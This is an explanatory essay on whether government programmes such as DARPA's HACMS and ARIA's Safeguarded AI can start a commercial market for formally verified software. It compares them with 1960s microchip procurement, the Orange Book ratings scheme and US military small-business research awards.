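# Government-seeded high-assurance programmes as tests of a first market, from DARPA's HACMS to ARIA's Safeguarded AI

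## Verified software, two government programmes and the idea of a first market

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a computer system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do. Researchers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, but developers still rely on testing alone for most software.

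Two government agencies have paid for verified systems before ordinary buyers asked for them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024. Both agencies hoped that others would take up, and eventually pay for, what they had funded. Their programmes offer some evidence on whether a government can start a market for software that comes with a proof.

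### What a proof establishes

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. The paper *seL4*, in which the makers of a verified kernel reported their work, contains a one-line example of what this can miss:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Here x, y and z are whole numbers. Suppose a tester runs the program with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16. Those two runs execute every line and take both branches, so test coverage is complete by the usual measure. But the program still divides by zero in the first branch when x = −1 and y = 0, and in the second when x = 0 and y = −1.

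Verification starts from a requirement, for instance that the fragment never divides by zero, whatever x and y are. To show this, one must prove that y is not zero whenever x is less than y, and that x is not zero in every other case. Both claims are false, and trying to prove them reveals the two bad inputs. If the programmer adds a check for zero before each division, both claims become provable. The result then holds for every pair of numbers the machine can represent, about 18 quintillion pairs for 32-bit integers.

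However, it holds only for the requirement as written. The smallest signed 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648, and dividing it by −1 gives a number one larger than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The repaired fragment still attempts that division, and a specification that rules out only division by zero allows it. Real verification projects face the same risk on a larger scale, which is why much of the skill lies in writing the specification.

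For all but small programs, finding the proof is the hard part. With the most powerful tools, called interactive theorem provers, a person guides the search and the machine fills in what it can. A small, separate program can check the finished proof mechanically. The check does not depend on who or what found the proof, so an untrusted AI system can search for it without weakening the result.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a range of formal methods. At one end, automatic tools can handle as much code as people can write but establish little, such as the absence of one kind of memory error. At the other end, interactive proof can establish full correctness, but in 2017 it took PhD-level expertise and had scaled only to programs of roughly 100,000 lines. A company that runs the automatic tools every day is a customer for formal methods, but this is weak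 evidence that it would buy interactive proof.

### A microkernel and what it cost to verify

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges, so a single bug in it can compromise the whole machine. A microkernel is a minimal kernel that only manages memory and threads, passes messages between programs, and controls what each program can access. Device drivers, file systems and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs. This shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. It also makes it possible to contain an attack. If the microkernel keeps programs apart as specified, an attacker who takes over a drone's camera software controls only the camera.

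seL4 is an open-source microkernel of this kind, from the Australian research institute NICTA. Its team finished the main proof in July 2009. They showed that the C code always behaves as a more abstract specification prescribes, which rules out crashes, buffer overflows and endless loops inside the kernel. They took the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code on trust. By the team's own account, the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation".

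People who want to convey how expensive this was usually cite one figure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a call for proposals, puts it at approximately 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, repeats the number and draws the moral that nobody could harden a power grid at that pace. Nora Ammann directs the ARIA programme. The seL4 team's own accounts, in Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, make it possible to see what such a total contains:

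| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Sum | 26.8 |

The correctness proof, including tools, took more than nine times the effort of writing the kernel. But a third of the total went into tools that later projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would need only 8 person-years for code and proof together, about twice what a standard costing model predicts for a comparable kernel with no assurance. They put the first kernel at $362 a line, before the security proofs, and a repeat at $127. They cited an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.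 Proof could therefore look cheap to a defence contractor that already had to certify at that level, but it would have at least doubled costs for a firm that shipped after ordinary testing.

The proof also needs more work whenever the code changes. When the team added one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code, re-establishing the proof took about a person-year, because the change upset assumptions used all over the kernel. Small local changes took much less work. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement to be proved, so a specification twice as long would need a proof roughly four times as long.

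These costs predate capable AI and have since fallen a long way. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers directed AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, for under $3,000 in subscriptions plus rented machines.

### HACMS and Safeguarded AI

DARPA published its call for HACMS proposals on 23 February 2012. DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) gave the goal as technology for building cyber-physical systems that are functionally correct and meet safety and security requirements. In such systems, software acts on physical or operational processes. The work ran in three phases of 18 months. Researchers tried their methods on open vehicles, such as a hobbyist quadcopter, and then helped industry apply them to restricted ones, such as Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Hired attackers failed to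 break into the hardened versions of either. Infosecurity Magazine, in *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security*, reported at the launch that the resulting tools would go to both the commercial and the defence software sectors. DARPA's retrospective case study, *HACMS*, does not give the programme's cost.

NICTA, which the Australian government funded, produced the original seL4 proof. The proof was nearly three years old when DARPA issued its call for HACMS, so HACMS did not pay for it. Fisher and colleagues wrote that the existence of seL4 and of CompCert, a verified compiler from the French institute INRIA, was crucial to DARPA's decision to go ahead. This makes it harder to credit HACMS with seL4's later customers. A company that adopts seL4 today is using a product of two governments' research budgets, and HACMS may have given the company the product, the confidence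 to use it, or neither.

Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA first aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees of safety. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA now aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, with cybersecurity as the leading application. ARIA has dropped a planned second phase of cyber-physical projects. In May 2026 it opened the £20m call for verified security software, in which it quotes the seL4 figure.

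The change of plan gave one of the programme's labels a second meaning. ARIA divides the work into numbered technical areas. Until May 2026 there were three: Technical Area 1 (TA1) for the underlying tools, TA2 for machine learning and TA3 for applications. ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning area. Ammann explains in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18m set aside for model training into tools. Applications then became TA2. "TA2" therefore means machine learning in an ARIA document from 2025, but in one from the summer of 2026 it means applications, the part of the programme that deals with potential users.

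Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who started HACMS after joining DARPA as a programme manager in 2011, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's 2026 call also cites HACMS as its real-world demonstration that verified systems can survive determined attack. The two programmes are therefore not independent experiments, because the later one builds on a particular reading of the earlier one. If HACMS proved the technology without finding customers for it, ARIA could face the same problem.

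### Beachheads, and three things public money can do

In business, a beachhead is a narrow first market where a product improves and gets cheaper until it can enter larger ones. The term comes from amphibious landings, where the first troops ashore hold a strip of coast so that others can follow. Good beachhead customers have such a pressing need that they accept a high price and an awkward product, and their payments fund learning to make a better one.

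The seL4 figures are an example of how this might work for proofs. By the team's estimate, paying for the first kernel would have cut the price of the second by almost two thirds, because the tools and know-how would already exist. But proofs grow with the size of the system, and customers in the next market may want bigger systems that change more often. A lower price per line in the first market therefore does not guarantee an affordable product in the second.

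Fisher and colleagues hoped for what they called a virtuous cycle, in which military agencies would begin to demand proofs of correctness in their procurement. Companies that wanted the contracts would have to build up the expertise and tools, and could then reuse them for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

The hope concerns commercial demand, meaning demand from buyers who use their own budgets, not a research grant, to pay for a product they want. An army counts as such a buyer when it orders verified radios out of its equipment budget, but not when it sponsors university research into whether a radio could be verified. Public research money can relate to commercial demand in three ways.

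Government programmes can lead private buyers to spend money they would otherwise have kept, either by showing doubters that a technology is possible or by funding the expensive first version with a grant. Economists call this crowding in.

Public money can also stand in for private demand, making the agency in effect the only customer. Engineers then have work, and verified components get built, only as long as the grants last. This differs from crowding out, in which public spending displaces private spending that would otherwise have happened, because there may have been no private buyers to displace.

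Alternatively, the money may only supply technology, and something else may have to create the demand, such as a wave of attacks, a new law or an insurer's conditions. Fisher and colleagues allowed for this too. They thought full proofs of correctness would probably always cost too much for some sectors, such as web entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. They also noted that society has traditionally not held software makers responsible for flaws in their code, and that verification might become a very good investment in industries where that changed.

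These cases are hard to tell apart while the grants are running, because they all have busy teams, working prototypes and interested visitors. They differ in who pays afterwards and why, and one programme can easily affect each of its products differently.

### Five questions to ask of each programme

A proof covers only the specification and relies on the trusted computing base, so an attacker can target anything outside the specification or beneath the trusted computing base. ARIA acknowledges in its call that specifications may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in deployment, so it funds an independent red team to attack the systems that the blue teams build. Good results against these attacks would show that there is something worth selling, but not whether anyone will buy it.

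DARPA speaks of "transition" when a military service or a company starts using a research result, and it reports that HACMS tools have transitioned to government, defence and commercial industry. But the term is also applied to work that stops short of a product in service. During the last phase of HACMS, researchers carried out what they called transition studies with several military programmes. Each study ended in a report on which tools might help, and some added a proof of concept.

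Do the users of seL4 pay for it without a grant? The kernel is free to download, so the number of users does not measure revenue. Evidence of payment would have to come from support contracts, the wages of engineers whom a company assigns to the kernel, or the price of a device that contains it. The source of the customer's money also matters, since a firm that buys verified software with money from another research contract still depends on research funding.

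A manufacturer might choose seL4 because it is open-source and fast, and regard the proof as an extra. Its verified code delivers a basic message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Better evidence that buyers pay for proof would be a tender that requires machine-checked proof, or a buyer who pays more for a verified component than for an unverified one that does the same job.

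A first market is a beachhead rather than a niche if costs then fall enough to open the next market, and AI has made this much harder to judge. The beachhead is working as intended if early customers pay for tools and trained people that make the next project cheaper. But a verified kernel for a few thousand dollars depends heavily on general-purpose AI models that neither DARPA nor ARIA built, and whose makers did not depend on sales of verified software. Proofs could become cheap enough for pacemakers without any help from a first market, so a fall in price counts in a programme's favour only to the extent that someone can trace it to what the programme or its customers paid for.

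## The view that a public demonstration creates buyers

The people who ran HACMS believed that verified software had become practical and that a working vehicle would show it. Fisher and colleagues wrote that formal methods had been expected for decades to produce software without exploitable bugs but had not done so. By the 2010s, processors were faster, good tools were publicly available, and automatic solvers had improved enormously. In one comparison they cite, run on a single 2011 machine, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 logic problems, and the best from 2011 took 40.

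Fisher and colleagues hoped that the quadcopter and the helicopter would prove secure systems possible and "spur investment in the area". Some years later, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* made the bolder claim that existing tools could secure nearly all of the US military's current and future systems. ARIA likewise wants its programmes to change what people think is possible or valuable.

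These hopes rest on the argument that companies do not order verified software because they doubt that it works in real products. Testing it is expensive, and a company that paid for a test would also be informing its competitors, so no company does. On this view, a government can pay for a public test instead. The test leaves behind free tools and engineers who know how to use them, which makes the next project cheaper, and companies then begin to order verified software with their own money.

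### Doubt, and the cost of removing it

Many people were sceptical about formal methods, even engineers with good reason to use them. A developer at Amazon Web Services wanted his colleagues to try model checking, which automatically explores the states a design can reach. In a tutorial, he avoided the term and spoke of "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". Fisher and colleagues think the neutral name let his audience listen with an open mind and helped the method spread through the company.

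A manufacturer can believe that verification works and still not buy it. Fisher and colleagues list other obstacles, including a shortage of formal-methods experts, whose number a 2006 study put below 5,000 worldwide, and the delay that proofs add to a product's launch. A demonstration can settle a worry about performance, as HACMS did when the Boeing helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, but it can't make a company care about security if its customers never ask for it. The view that demonstrations create buyers therefore fits an aerospace contractor that wants secure software and doubts it can get it, but not a firm that makes cheap baby monitors.

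A contractor that does care could in principle run its own test. Suppose a convincing test costs $10 million and the answer is worth $3 million to each of ten manufacturers. The answer would be worth $30 million to them together, but a manufacturer that paid for the test alone would lose $7 million. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND case study of the microelectronics industry, Slomovic (1988) argues more generally that companies do less research than society would want because they bear the risk of failure and cannot be sure of keeping the gains from success.

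Sellers sometimes pay for a demonstration themselves because they expect to profit from the resulting sales. This works when the seller owns the product. Anyone may copy seL4 and the HACMS quadcopter code for free, so a company that paid to demonstrate their value would get only a small part of the benefit.

The ten manufacturers could also share the cost, but competitors find this hard. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, describes SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chipmakers founded in 1987. The federal government initially paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Even with that subsidy, the members never carried out their original plan to share sensitive manufacturing know-how with direct rivals.

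### From a successful test to a paid order

In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher credits the success of the HACMS attack tests with prompting a clause in a US defence authorisation act that directed the Defense Department to study methods developed under HACMS and similar programmes. Studying methods is far from buying them, but the clause suggests that a public test can change what people outside the field take seriously.

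The design of HACMS partly answers an objection a sceptical manufacturer might raise, that the programme showed only what some of the world's best researchers can do with DARPA's money. Only researchers with ties to Boeing could work on the Boeing helicopter, so people inside a contractor had to apply methods that others had developed on the quadcopter. They also did not have to replace all of the helicopter's software. They could verify the critical components and confine the rest so that a fault there could not spread. Fisher and colleagues compare this approach to a seismic retrofit, in which builders put new foundations under an old building. It made verification look feasible for a company with a large stock of old code, but it did not establish what the work would cost on the open market.

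Publishing tools and training people can bring that cost down, and the transistor is an encouraging precedent. In September 1951 Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented, held a symposium on it for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists. The US military then distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. HACMS was similarly open. *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*, published by Galois, one of the programme's contractors, notes that all the software behind the quadcopter's flight controller is open-source, and describes HACMS as a catalyst for two companies that Galois has since spun out.

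However, free code can still be hard to use. DARPA concedes that formal-methods tools are less polished than ordinary ones, need more investment up front and have a steep learning curve. It has been funding another programme, PROVERS, to make them usable by non-experts, which suggests that HACMS did not make them accessible enough for most engineering teams. Demand was also different for the transistor. The companies that attended Bell Laboratories' second symposium in 1952, on how to manufacture transistors, had each paid a $25,000 licence fee, so they were already spending their own money to get into the business.

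Even a demonstration that succeeds technically may produce no orders. Between 1950 and 1953, the US Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which aimed to shrink electronic circuits and automate their assembly. Slomovic writes that the project was a technical success but that new ways of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it ended. SEMATECH's members helped pay to develop new manufacturing equipment, but Mowery found that they were not consistently willing to buy the commercial models.

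Fisher and colleagues' virtuous cycle begins with military procurement, so they did not expect a test to lead directly to private orders. Their forecast depends on the government buying verified systems as well as funding research into them. The early history of the microchip shows how much difference government purchases can make.

### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

An integrated circuit combines many transistors and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding miniaturisation research, but according to Slomovic the integrated circuit did not fit any of their programmes.

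The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced. Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a machine that Kilby's colleague Harvey Cragon built in 1961 to demonstrate them to the US Air Force, with 587 integrated circuits doing the work of 8,500 transistors and other components. It was a research demonstration much like the HACMS quadcopter, and it did not persuade the private sector to adopt the circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reports that there was still sharp debate about the technology in 1963, and that IBM shipped no computer containing integrated circuits until 1969.

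Two government decisions took integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest consumer. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that one division of the contractor North American Aviation had ordered $16 million worth of the circuits, about a fifth of all US shipments that year.

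Slomovic gives the shipments for each year. Subtracting the government's purchases from the total shows how quickly other buyers followed:

| Year | Total shipments ($m) | To the US government ($m) | To all other buyers ($m) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
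| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and Mowery reproduces another series that puts the government's share in 1965 at only 55%. But both series show the same steep decline, and in Mowery's the share had fallen to 10% by 1978. The share fell because private buyers increased their spending faster than the government, which also spent more every year.

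Prices fell just as steeply. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the average price of an integrated circuit would drop from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970, and one simple circuit made by Fairchild already cost 99 cents when the article appeared.

Much of this came from practice. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of a manufacturer's cumulative output cut unit cost by 20 to 30%. If r is the saving per doubling, a Q-fold increase in cumulative output multiplies unit cost by (1 − r)^(log₂ Q). A hundredfold increase in cumulative output therefore cuts unit cost to between 9% and 23% of its original level. Military orders raised cumulative output quickly, which brought prices down to a level at which commercial customers wanted the product.

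Economic historians cannot observe the 1960s without Apollo and Minuteman, so they cannot be certain that the orders created the chip industry. Slomovic considers the possibility that the orders only brought it forward by a few years, since telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed something similar. She also thinks it likely that new chips led to new uses, which then required better chips. Still, this is about as clear a case of crowding in as economic history offers, because private purchases rose from almost nothing to nearly $200 million a year within six years of the first large government orders.

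### How a bulk order differs from a research demonstration

It is also a case of a government buying a product, whereas HACMS and Safeguarded AI pay for research. The prospect of a bulk order can affect a supplier before the order is signed. Mowery argues that the prospect of large military contracts worked like a prize and led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in a circuit that the armed forces would want. He gives a similar account of the IBM 650, a 1950s computer. The federal government was expected to buy 50 of the 250 machines IBM forecast it would sell, and those expected sales influenced IBM's decision to begin full-scale development. IBM eventually sold 1,800.

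After signing a contract, the supplier has income, a user who complains when the product fails, and a reason to make the next batch more cheaply. The US military also insisted that a second company be able to make each circuit, so suppliers had to share designs and know-how with competitors. It was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales.

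A research contract pays for engineers' time and usually ends with a prototype, some code and a report. The engineers learn that they can build the thing, but not what a customer would pay for it, and they have no repeat order to fill. HACMS produced a few hardened vehicles and a set of studies on where else its tools might help, but it had no equivalent of the Minuteman contract.

The comparison needs adjusting for software because a developer learns nothing about proof by copying a verified kernel, whereas a factory gets better at making chips by making more of them. Verification takes less effort when the same people verify one system after another with the same tools, as in the seL4 team's estimate that a second kernel would take 8 person-years. An agency that wanted to do for verified software what the Air Force did for chips would therefore have to order many different verified systems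 over a period of years.

A later chip programme shows that a government can fund advanced technology and still have trouble buying it. By 1980 commercial customers dominated the chip market, and military electronics had fallen behind. The Defense Department responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, planned to last six years and cost slightly more than $200 million. It lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic, writing before it ended, reported that it had met the technical goals of its first phase, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the time. But the separate effort to get the new chips into weapons had gone badly, which she blamed on officials who had become less willing to risk their budgets on untried technology. Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives.

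This is an awkward precedent for HACMS, because the virtuous cycle also starts with the US military as the buyer. If weapons programmes were reluctant to adopt faster chips that the Defense Department had paid to develop, they may be just as reluctant to require proofs. Mowery concludes from the history of electronics that research spending alone rarely brings about rapid adoption.

### Defence research and private research

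There is nevertheless good statistical evidence that government research funding can draw in private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examined whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when their government spends more. It compared private research spending with government funding in earlier years, using data on industries across the OECD's mostly rich member countries and on individual firms in France.

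A simple correlation would be misleading here because governments may favour industries that are already about to take off, where private spending would have risen anyway. They may also prop up declining industries, which would hide a real benefit. To avoid this problem, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research. When a country rearms, research money flows to aerospace much more than to food processing, and this has more to do with foreign threats than with either industry's commercial prospects. Such changes are therefore closer to an experiment than ordinary funding decisions are.

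They found crowding in, meaning that when government-funded research rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by roughly 5%. The dollar effect depends on how much each side already spends. In an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and companies spend $400 million, a 10% government increase would add $10 million, and companies would add about $20 million. If companies also spent $100 million, the same government increase would bring in only about $5 million from them.

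This supports the idea that public research money can stimulate private spending rather than merely replace it. But the estimate is an average over whole industries, and much of the money behind it differs from a HACMS grant. Mowery notes that development work, rather than basic research, has historically dominated the US defence research budget. A company developing a fighter's radar can usually expect orders if the radar works, whereas HACMS contractors had much less reason to expect any. Rearmament also tends to increase equipment orders along with research money, so some of the private spending may be a response to expected sales.

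Private research spending is also an imperfect measure of demand. It rises when a carmaker hires ten verification specialists to experiment with seL4, even if the company never puts a verified component in a car. It doesn't count a carmaker that buys a finished verified component off the shelf, although this is the kind of customer Fisher and colleagues hoped for.

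## The view that public money stands in for buyers who never come

A company can spend its own money on high-assurance software and still find no customers. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest US computer makers, spent years on a kernel meant to earn the US government's top security rating, and cancelled it before sale. This fits the view that the state will remain the main customer for verified software. On this view, a demonstration cannot bring in enough private buyers to change that, because most buyers either cannot tell whether software is secure or gain too little from security to cover its cost.

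### Security that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof explained in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* how good products can vanish from a market even though buyers want them. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows which cars are bad and the buyer does not. Software security is similar, because the owner of a router can measure its speed but not how easily an attacker could take it over.

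Suppose a manufacturer can build an insecure router for $60 and a secure one for $120. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay $80 for the insecure router and $150 for the secure one. Both would sell, and the secure one would create more value, $30 per router compared with $20.

Now suppose the routers look identical, and buyers believe that half of those on sale are secure. An average router is then worth $115 to them, and they will not pay more. The maker of secure routers loses $5 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realise that only insecure routers remain, and the price falls to $80.

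If buyers believe that a share s of the routers is secure, they will pay 80 + 70s dollars. This covers the $120 cost only when s is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Even then the market is unstable, because any manufacturer could switch to the insecure design, save $60 a unit and charge the same price.

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can counter the problem. A machine-checked proof has an advantage over these because a buyer's own computer can check it, but the check confirms only that the code meets its specification. Few buyers can judge whether the specification rules out the attacks they fear, so most would need an expert they trust to read it for them.

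Even fully informed buyers may pay too little for security, because much of the harm from insecure products falls on other people. Attackers often take over home routers to flood other people's websites with traffic, and the owner may never notice. In the example, buyers would pay $70 extra for security because they bore all the harm themselves. If owners bear only $30 of the harm and strangers bear the other $40, an informed owner values the secure router at $110, which is less than it costs to make. Replacing an insecure router with a secure one would still prevent $70 of harm for $60, but neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to do it.

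The seller would have a reason to make the secure router if it had to pay for the damage caused by an insecure one. An insecure router would then cost the seller $130, with $60 to build it and $70 in compensation, so the secure one would be cheaper. But software licences usually disclaim liability, and the company that could have prevented the damage seldom pays for it.

### The Orange Book

The US government once tried to act as the trusted expert. In the early 1970s the armed forces wanted computers that could hold classified files and also serve users who were not cleared to read them. A 1972 study for the Air Force estimated that doing without such machines cost $100 million a year, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Officials first planned to pay contractors to develop the machines, but in the late 1970s they decided instead to rate the security of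 products that companies would develop for the open market.

A new centre at the National Security Agency published the rating criteria in August 1983. People called them the Orange Book. The centre expected companies to get their existing products rated at a modest level, C2, and then to work their way up as demand grew. Its staff nicknamed the next level, B1, "training wheels". Lipner's tally of completed evaluations shows how far companies climbed:

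| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and a log of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the specification fits the model | 4 |

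Only four of the 76 evaluations were at A1, and the totals include repeat evaluations of new versions. Even A1 required a proof only about the design, not the code, which is less than the seL4 team later achieved. An early draft included a higher class, A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

The government did create demand at the lower end. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most companies had their standard operating systems rated at C2, so officials could hardly avoid buying one. The government was a less dependable customer for stronger systems. One supplier recalled tenders that implied strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened.

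Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first A1 product. It sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. A1 and B3 systems have the same security functions, but A1 requires the developer to show more rigorously that they work, so this is close to a direct estimate of what formal proof was worth to customers. Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3.

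### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital conceived its kernel in 1981, judged it feasible in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) describe the product as a high-assurance virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. It had almost 50,000 executable statements and was several times the size of seL4.

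Full tests outside the company began in late 1989 and went well, and the developers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible at the time, attributes the decision to an insufficient market, but some of the engineers thought there were enough potential users.

US export controls were part of the reason high-assurance systems found few buyers. The rules for B3 and A1 operating systems were so onerous that they would probably have hindered many sales, even to close NATO allies. A company with years of development costs to recover was therefore largely limited to American customers, mostly the parts of the US government that handled classified data.

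The product was also out of date. The machines it was designed for were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, and potential users complained. The kernel was built for time-sharing, in which many people use one central computer, but customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but its managers were not convinced that sales would ever repay the cost.

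Pursuing assurance caused some of these problems. Formal work and government evaluation took years, while ordinary products improved. High-assurance systems then reached the market late and at a high price, so officials bought cheaper, newer products, and low sales kept the price high. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a US military data network, earned an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation, but it had been developed for the Defense Department and did not need other customers.

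Digital's work would have appeared in statistics as private research spending, the measure that Moretti and colleagues used to detect crowding in. The Orange Book persuaded companies to invest but did not bring them the customers they had invested to win.

### What the buyers were turning down

The Orange Book is a weaker precedent for verified software than these sales figures suggest, because customers were rejecting its required features as well as the proof. From B1 upwards, every system had to enforce mandatory secrecy labels, which stop users from passing on classified information even if they want to. Commercial customers had no use for these labels. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about keeping them secret.

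The labels could be a nuisance even in the armed forces. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with a military message system, which showed that software based on the standard secrecy model was almost unusable. Each class combined functions with a level of assurance, so a bank that wanted a simple product with a very strong proof had no rating to ask for. European governments later separated functions from assurance in their own schemes.

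Buyers also could not rely on the ratings to identify products that would resist attack. In the late 1990s, around the time the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, independent researchers began publicising flaws in commercial software. Lipner writes that rated products fared no better under attack than others. Buyers who ignored the ratings were therefore not necessarily undervaluing security. HACMS produced more relevant evidence because it hired attackers to try to break into its vehicles.

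Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how companies built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes it asked for. The first point is a serious problem for the virtuous cycle that Fisher and colleagues described, which relies on military procurement to make companies invest in proof. The Air Force and NASA could transform the microchip industry in the 1960s because they bought nearly all of its early output. By the 1980s the government was one of many customers for computers, and a company could prosper without doing what it asked.

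### Companies that live on research awards

Some companies do well from research funding without finding any other customer. The US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme has made awards to small companies since the 1980s. Policymakers complain about "SBIR mills", which win award after award but show little interest in selling a product to private customers or, on a large scale, to the military.

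*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examined whether how the Air Force words its competitions affects this. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies in detail what it wants, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

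Successful applicants may be better companies to begin with, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of an award. Howell and colleagues instead compared companies that scored just above and just below the cut-off for an award. Three evaluators score each application independently, and the available budget determines the cut-off. Companies on either side of it should be much alike, so the award is the likely cause of any later difference between them. The main analysis covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before, and followed them until January 2023.

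Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital by 12 percentage points, against a sample average of about 7%. It raised the chance of a later military contract outside SBIR by 11.4 points, against an average of about 17%. Winners also became more likely to obtain a patent. Conventional awards made companies more likely to win further SBIR awards but had no positive effect on any of these other outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 in the first phase and open awards about $50,000.

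The benefits of the open competitions do not seem to come simply from attracting better start-ups. The competitions did draw younger companies, more of them from places such as Silicon Valley, but the benefits did not depend on a company's age or size. They also appeared among companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Winning a conventional competition did lead to more patenting when its topic was worded less narrowly. Howell and colleagues think open awards work partly because companies can adapt something they are already developing for private customers, and can then show investors that a large military buyer is interested.

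This suggests that a publicly funded product is most likely to have the state as its only customer when only the state asked for it. HACMS resembled a conventional competition in that DARPA decided what kind of system it wanted, although its goal was far broader than a new aircraft coating. A HACMS contractor that already had a product in mind for private customers would have been in a better position than one that set out only to meet DARPA's goal.

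Even the good results from open awards are not direct evidence of commercial demand. Venture capitalists invest in companies because they expect customers, and they are often wrong. A later military contract may come from an equipment budget, but it may also pay for more research. The defence company Anduril is a striking success for the programme, but its customer was still the state. It received its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and went on to win at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

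### Whether public money drives private money out

Dependence on awards is different from crowding out, in which public spending displaces private spending. In verification, crowding out would most plausibly happen through the shortage of experts. If the world had only 5,000 of them, an agency that hired 50 for a research programme might take some from a chipmaker that would have paid them to verify a product, or raise salaries until the chipmaker gave up on hiring them. A free verified kernel could also undercut a company that hoped to sell its own.

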